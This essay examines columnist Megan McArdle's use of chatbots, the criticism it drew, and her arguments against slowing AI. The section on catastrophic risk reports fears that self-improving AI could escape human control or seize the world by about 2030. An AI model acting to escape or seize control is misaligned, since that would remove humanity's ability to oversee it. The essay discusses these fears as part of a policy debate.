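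In a passage quoted by Goforth in *A Journalist's AI 'Go Bag'*, McArdle wrote that the first thing in a journalist's "go bag", the supplies preppers keep by the door, should be skill with AI tools. She told readers to keep up with new releases and to spend time every week pushing the limits of the tools and of their own abilities. They should start by trying to get a chatbot to do their job, then ask it to write a children's book, invent a game or solve cold fusion. She didn't much care whether it succeeded, because people learn what they could do with the tool by trying.

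This is sensible advice for an individual, and it's easy to follow. Someone who tests a chatbot every week will have a better idea of which tasks it does badly than someone who tried it once in 2023. But it is also a milder form of the medicine McArdle had discussed a year before, because it asks workers to adapt to a change they can't stop. The advice can help a journalist stay ahead of colleagues, but it can't help all of them if newspapers need fewer journalists.

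Christopher Jones, who wrote the Falls Church response, pasted McArdle's column into ChatGPT and asked for a thoughtful newspaper column in reply. He got one in about five seconds, and it took almost no skill. As the tools become easier to use, employers will pay less for experience in using them, but knowing whether the result is any good remains valuable.

### McArdle's own chatbots

On Friday, March 27, 2026, a dispute broke out over posts on X in which McArdle described how she used AI in her work. Her list appears partly in Hanania (2026), in *Let Bad Writers Use AI to Compose Text*, and partly in The Argument's *Yeah, this is going to suck*:

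- finding things to read, and explaining confusing parts of academic papers
- transcribing interviews
- generating objections to a column's thesis
- suggesting cuts when a draft is too long
- sharpening questions for podcast guests
- checking facts

McArdle advised other journalists to treat a chatbot as part intern, part fact-checker and part "first-pass editor", which should do the grunt work and not "inspire" them. In a later column, quoted in Ingram's *Using AI to write isn't always wrong and other heresies*, she said that she never involved AI in outlining or writing, because her kind of writing "is a way that humans learn together". Khanya Mtshali wrote in Africa Is a Country that McArdle had asked a chatbot for a column in her style as an experiment, and thrown it away because it didn't sound like her.

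Some of the reaction was just abuse. A philosopher at Rutgers said that in a healthier media culture she would "at the very least" have been fired, and the newsletter writer Rusty Foster said AI couldn't be worse at her job than she was. Other critics made arguments that deserve an answer.

#### Accuracy and disclosure

Becca Rothfeld of The New Yorker, in *new writing + a scandal in plain sight*, objected that McArdle was handing fact-checking to a technology with a record of making things up. The day before the dispute began, Emily Bell wrote in Columbia Journalism Review that a European journalist had apologized for using AI to fabricate quotes, including one from Bell. According to OSNews, the technology site Ars Technica deleted an article after the man it quoted pointed out that an AI had invented his words. A Post op-ed excerpted by Currier (2026) described a book about AI's effect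 on knowledge that contained fabricated quotes.

In a larger test, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists grade about 3,000 answers that four popular AI assistants gave to questions about the news. Their *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reported that 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem and 20 percent had major accuracy problems. The assistants were free versions from spring 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best models McArdle could have used a year later.

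How much a chatbot's mistakes matter depends on the task. If it checks a finished column and raises a false alarm, McArdle loses a few minutes. If it misses an error, the column is no worse than before, provided that a person has also checked it. She described the chatbot as a supplementary fact-checker. If it invents a source, she will usually find out when she tries to open it. The riskiest use on her list is probably having it explain academic papers, because she asks about the parts that confuse her, where she would struggle to notice a mistake.

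Rothfeld also accused McArdle of breaking the Post's own standards, which promise openness about "how and when we use AI", because her columns carried no notes about her use of it. Rothfeld seems to have been wrong that McArdle got story ideas from AI, since Mtshali, who was just as hostile, reported that McArdle was emphatic that she didn't. The complaint about disclosure is stronger. Columbia Journalism Review's *How journalists can make AI work for them* recommends checking everything a chatbot asserts and telling readers, as far as possible, how the information was obtained. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reports that the Post makes guest writers confirm that AI neither created nor "manipulated" their submissions, a rule that would arguably forbid the cuts a chatbot suggests to McArdle.

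Ingram replied that nobody discloses a Google search or a colleague's help, and he was torn about where disclosure should begin. But Richard Hanania, who defended McArdle and would even let writers use AI to compose text, thought writers must disclose whatever readers might find relevant. After that weekend, it was hard to argue that readers didn't care about AI use. McArdle had been open on X about her habits, and a standing note beside her column would have answered most of the objection.

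#### Thinking

Matthew Cole, a teacher, said that McArdle sounded like his students when he caught them using AI. They tell him that they only used it for brainstorming, outlining and editing, and he answers that those tasks are most of writing. Mtshali similarly defended drudgery, arguing that research, transcription and checking are how writers discover that their original idea was wrong, so writers who give up these tasks also give up chances to think again. Bret Stephens (2026), in *I'm Begging You*, went further that August and told readers not to let AI even organize their notes.

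Students and columnists write for different purposes, which weakens the comparison between them. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by Willison (2026), distinguishes "gym tasks", which people do for the exercise, from "work tasks", which they do for the result. His students write policy memos to learn to think, and nobody needs the memos themselves. A newspaper column is mostly a work task. Yglesias (2026) similarly argued in *Journalists should use A.I. more* that journalism exists to inform the public and that how it is produced matters less. He thought AI could help good reporters who write badly, now that few newsrooms can afford the editors who used to help them.

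However, people also build and maintain their skills by working. McArdle can judge a chatbot's objections because she spent more than 20 years arguing without one, so her list is much safer for her than for a 23-year-old who adopts it in a first job. A critic of AI in schools, writing for the National Education Policy Center, asked what happens when the people who are supposed to catch a machine's mistakes have relied on it all their lives.

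Her limit on using AI was also reasonable, though not obvious. She did her own outlining but asked the chatbot for objections to her thesis, and a good objection can change a column more than an outline does. As she pointed out, though, human editors have always raised objections to writers' arguments, and a columnist who asks for them is probably thinking more than one who doesn't. People read an opinion column partly to learn what a particular person thinks, so few would accept the defense offered later that year by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who used AI to write an op-ed for The Wall Street Journal. Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026) quoted him comparing it to doing math with a calculator, but a sum has the same answer whoever works it out. Nover (2026), in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*, reported that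 the Journal's editorial page editor called AI a "fact of modern life".

#### Labor

Mtshali also objected that the advice came from a columnist with a salary and a staff behind her, who was recommending software to do the work after newspapers had been shedding writers for 25 years. A newspaper that uses a chatbot as an intern may not hire a human one. This fear had some basis. Ingram described a Fortune writer who had used AI to publish more than 600 stories since the previous July, and whose articles drew a fifth of the magazine's traffic in the second half of 2025.

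The Argument observed that McArdle had not proposed anything like this, and that the anger was mostly about what might come next. It compared journalists to the musicians who fought commercial recording in the 1940s. Live music later made more money than ever, but jukeboxes still replaced many working musicians in hotels and restaurants. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) complained that nobody was asking "whether the jobs that survive will still be worth doing".

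McArdle had described this feeling in 2024, when she wrote that people care about their role as producers. Mtshali defended slow, tedious work as valuable to the person who does it, which is close to what McArdle said factory workers had kept telling people like her. McArdle is similarly attached to her own writing. She threw out the chatbot's imitation of her column because it was poor, but her stated reason for doing her own writing would still apply if the imitation had been good.

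## Whether AI should be slowed or regulated

On April 9, 2025, a month before she told readers to become AI preppers, McArdle gave a talk at the TED conference in Vancouver called *I'll probably lose my job to AI. Here's why that's OK*. She accepted that AI could end the careers of many people like her, but argued that its development should continue because halting progress would steal from future people.

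### The Luddites and their descendants

McArdle compared today's professionals with the Luddites, the English textile workers who destroyed machinery in the 1810s because it threatened their trades. Jonathan Kay summarized the comparison in *Lessons from the Luddites on Adapting to AI*, where he introduced his interview with her for Quillette's podcast. Most countries lost their textile jobs long ago, and McArdle expected AI to make millions of office workers obsolete in the same way, including people who produce spreadsheets, memos and journalism. But industrialization eventually brought enormous benefits, and she was confident that AI would too. She also saw some good in the breakup of professional work cultures, since people might spend more time with their families and find jobs that depend on human connection.

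The charge of stealing follows from this comparison. If the Luddites had stopped mechanization for good, they would have kept their trades and people living now would be far poorer. McArdle's audience would have been among the victims, which gives them reason to hesitate before doing the same to their own descendants. This argument is a useful correction to ordinary politics, in which threatened workers can vote and strike but people not yet born cannot. It also resembles her 2009 argument about the drugs that nobody would invent under price controls.

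"Steal" is probably too strong a word, though, because future people would miss out on something they had never had, whereas a weaver whose trade disappeared lost something he already had. And if the gains from AI are as large as McArdle expects, governments could afford to support people who lose their careers while development goes on. She makes a good argument against a permanent halt, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the change.

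The argument works only if AI keeps producing gains, the gains reach most people, and people survive to enjoy them. After two centuries of growth since the Luddites, it is reasonable to expect continued gains.

It is less certain that the gains will spread. Economic historians still argue about British wages in the Luddites' time, but many think ordinary workers' pay grew slowly until about the 1840s, even as output rose. A weaver who lost his trade at 30 in 1812 would have been nearly 60 by then, so what Kay called "short-term pain" could last most of a working life. Pay eventually rose, partly because factories needed so many workers. If AI can do most office work by itself, employers won't need people as much, and workers may have to get their share of the gains through lower prices, investments or government payments.

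### A fight over power

The technology journalist Brian Merchant wrote *Blood in the Machine*, a sympathetic history of the Luddites, and has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. When Bateman and Merchant (2026) discussed the parallel between the Luddites and these workers on the podcast The World Unpacked, they focused on a centuries-long power struggle in which bosses use new technology to make workers less skilled and less secure.

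Working conditions are a large part of Merchant's story. In 99% Invisible's *Blood in the Machine*, he said that weavers at home had worked among family and could take breaks to walk in the garden, while factory workers spent their days in a six-story building full of cloth fiber, where somebody else decided when they could rest. The new machines took less skill to run, so owners could hire children, women and weavers who had fallen on hard times. The owners deliberately built their factories outside the major towns, where the public was less likely to see what went on.

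Much of the history supports this reading. The attacks began in 1811 in Nottinghamshire, where knitters broke stocking frames, machines that had existed for more than 200 years. The knitters complained mainly about low pay and about employers who used the frames to make shoddy goods. They had few legal ways to press those complaints because trade unions were illegal. In 1812 Parliament introduced the death penalty for breaking frames.

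If Merchant is right, there was an option besides stopping the machines or accepting whatever their owners did. In 1833 Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and appointed inspectors to enforce the ban. British industry kept growing, and later generations still got cheap cloth. ProPublica's union tried something similar in 2026 when it bargained for protections in how ProPublica uses AI.

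But better employers could not have kept hand weaving competitive with power looms, and a law firm that treats its staff well may still need fewer lawyers once AI can draft contracts. Merchant also interviewed only people whose work AI had already disrupted, so he can show how some employers use it against their workers, but not how common this is or how many other workers it has helped. McArdle explains better than Merchant why the old trades disappeared, though he gives a better explanation of why it was so miserable for the people in them.

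### The risk of catastrophe

Some AI researchers worry about losing control of very advanced systems, which they believe could lead to mass death or even human extinction. The TED podcast that carried McArdle's talk also ran one by Yoshua Bengio, the world's most-cited computer scientist, titled "Will AI make humans extinct?" If an AI system that could escape human control is possible, past growth does not show that it is safe, because none of the machines behind that growth, such as the looms of 1812, could have escaped.

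The worry reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee, resigned over it. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, Yglesias (2026) wrote that Coxon saw a non-trivial chance of human extinction from an AI powerful enough to keep improving itself. Yglesias thought little of the resignation at first, but it became a huge national story after a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

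Coxon told the television host Bret Baier that unless developers slowed down, AI that improves itself might be able to seize control of the world by about 2030. He said an arms race would be disastrous "in a way that no other human activity ...", directly denying that earlier technologies are a good guide to this one. The Daily Wire's *only a few people win from ai hysteria everyone else loses* quoted the interview and scorned Coxon for becoming, "out of nowhere", a Good Samaritan calling for regulation. But he could be right about the danger even if his motives were poor.

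The objection is especially awkward for McArdle because she appeals to the interests of future people, who lose far more from extinction than from delay. Suppose humanity has another thousand years and each year counts the same. Even if a one-year pause wasted a whole year of that future, the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in a thousand. People alive today have a better case for speed, since some will die waiting for a cure that AI might have found sooner.

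This calculation assumes that a pause would make AI safer, which is far from obvious. Researchers might use the time to learn how to control advanced systems, or less careful developers might use it to catch up. The probability of catastrophe is also a matter of judgment, and nobody can calculate it from past cases. Still, anyone who thinks the risk is close to zero needs a reason other than the success of the textile industry.

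The psychologist Steven Pinker did offer such reasons in a 2026 open letter, arguing that AI might not be so dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker's public writing on the subject had been "dishonorable". Their exchange was about the properties of AI, whereas Kay's summary of McArdle's talk is about careers and prosperity. In the available sources, McArdle neither answers the objection nor estimates the risk.

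### Measures short of a halt

McArdle's argument is much weaker against milder measures than against a halt. A permanent ban would deprive future people of everything AI could have given them, but a few weeks of testing before a model's release would take almost nothing from them. A law against using cloned voices for fraud might not slow development at all. The Washington Post's *Where AI will be in a year — and in a decade*, an episode of Reasonably Optimistic, starts with scams and voice cloning. In it, McArdle and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, discuss how to govern AI and who really controls it when technology companies set their own limits.

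Some people oppose even light regulation because it might become more restrictive. President Trump called off the signing of an executive order under which leading AI companies would have shared their most powerful models with national security agencies before releasing them. A Post editorial, quoted in The Glittering Eye's *Who Should Regulate What?*, welcomed his decision, arguing that even a voluntary review "could have hardened into a government chokepoint".

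That was the newspaper's position and is not evidence of McArdle's, though she made a similar argument in 2009, when she warned that public health insurance would lead to price controls. Holbo's objection to her then could also be made to the editorial. Voluntary reviews might well become compulsory, but the case against them depends on how likely that is and on what the reviews would achieve in the meantime. Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, can find hidden weaknesses in the software of critical systems. If security agencies see such a model early, they have a chance to get the weaknesses fixed before criminals can use it to find them.

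Rules can also serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) described critics who feared that talk of doom would help giants such as Microsoft and Google by implying that only a few large corporations should be allowed to build advanced AI. Governments might then protect those corporations with rules the industry had designed. This is a good reason to be suspicious of expensive licenses, but a weaker objection to testing requirements that apply only to the most powerful models, since small companies can rarely afford to build those.

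The alternative to regulation is to trust companies to restrain themselves, and the events at OpenAI in November 2023 are not encouraging. The nonprofit board that controlled the company fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, saying only that he had been "less than candid" with it. More than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to quit, and within days Altman was back and three of the directors who had removed him were gone. CJR reported tension between Altman and one of those directors, Helen Toner, who wanted to develop AI much more slowly. The technology analyst Benedict Evans thought an attempt to slow AI down would end up accelerating it. The firing showed how little power the board had once the staff and investors were against it, though it may not have been a test of safety policy, since the reasons for it were disputed. The available sources contain no comment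 by McArdle on the firing or on any specific AI law.

Competition with China makes restraint even harder. In the Washington Post episode *The temperature is rising on AI. What comes next?*, McArdle and Damir Marusic, an editor in the paper's opinion section, discussed AI's risks, the inevitability of its development and what the United States must do to stay competitive. The episode followed the announcement of Mythos and violent incidents connected with opposition to data centers.

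The argument that AI is inevitable is separate from the one in the TED talk. If nobody can stop AI, a country that tries to will fall behind, but it won't deprive future generations of anything, because somebody else will build it. Merchant isn't worried about Chinese models. Coxon does fear an arms race, and concluded from it that countries have to cooperate. The race is a good reason for the United States not to stop alone, but a poor reason to reject an agreement that also restrains China. Each side would need some way to check that the other was complying.
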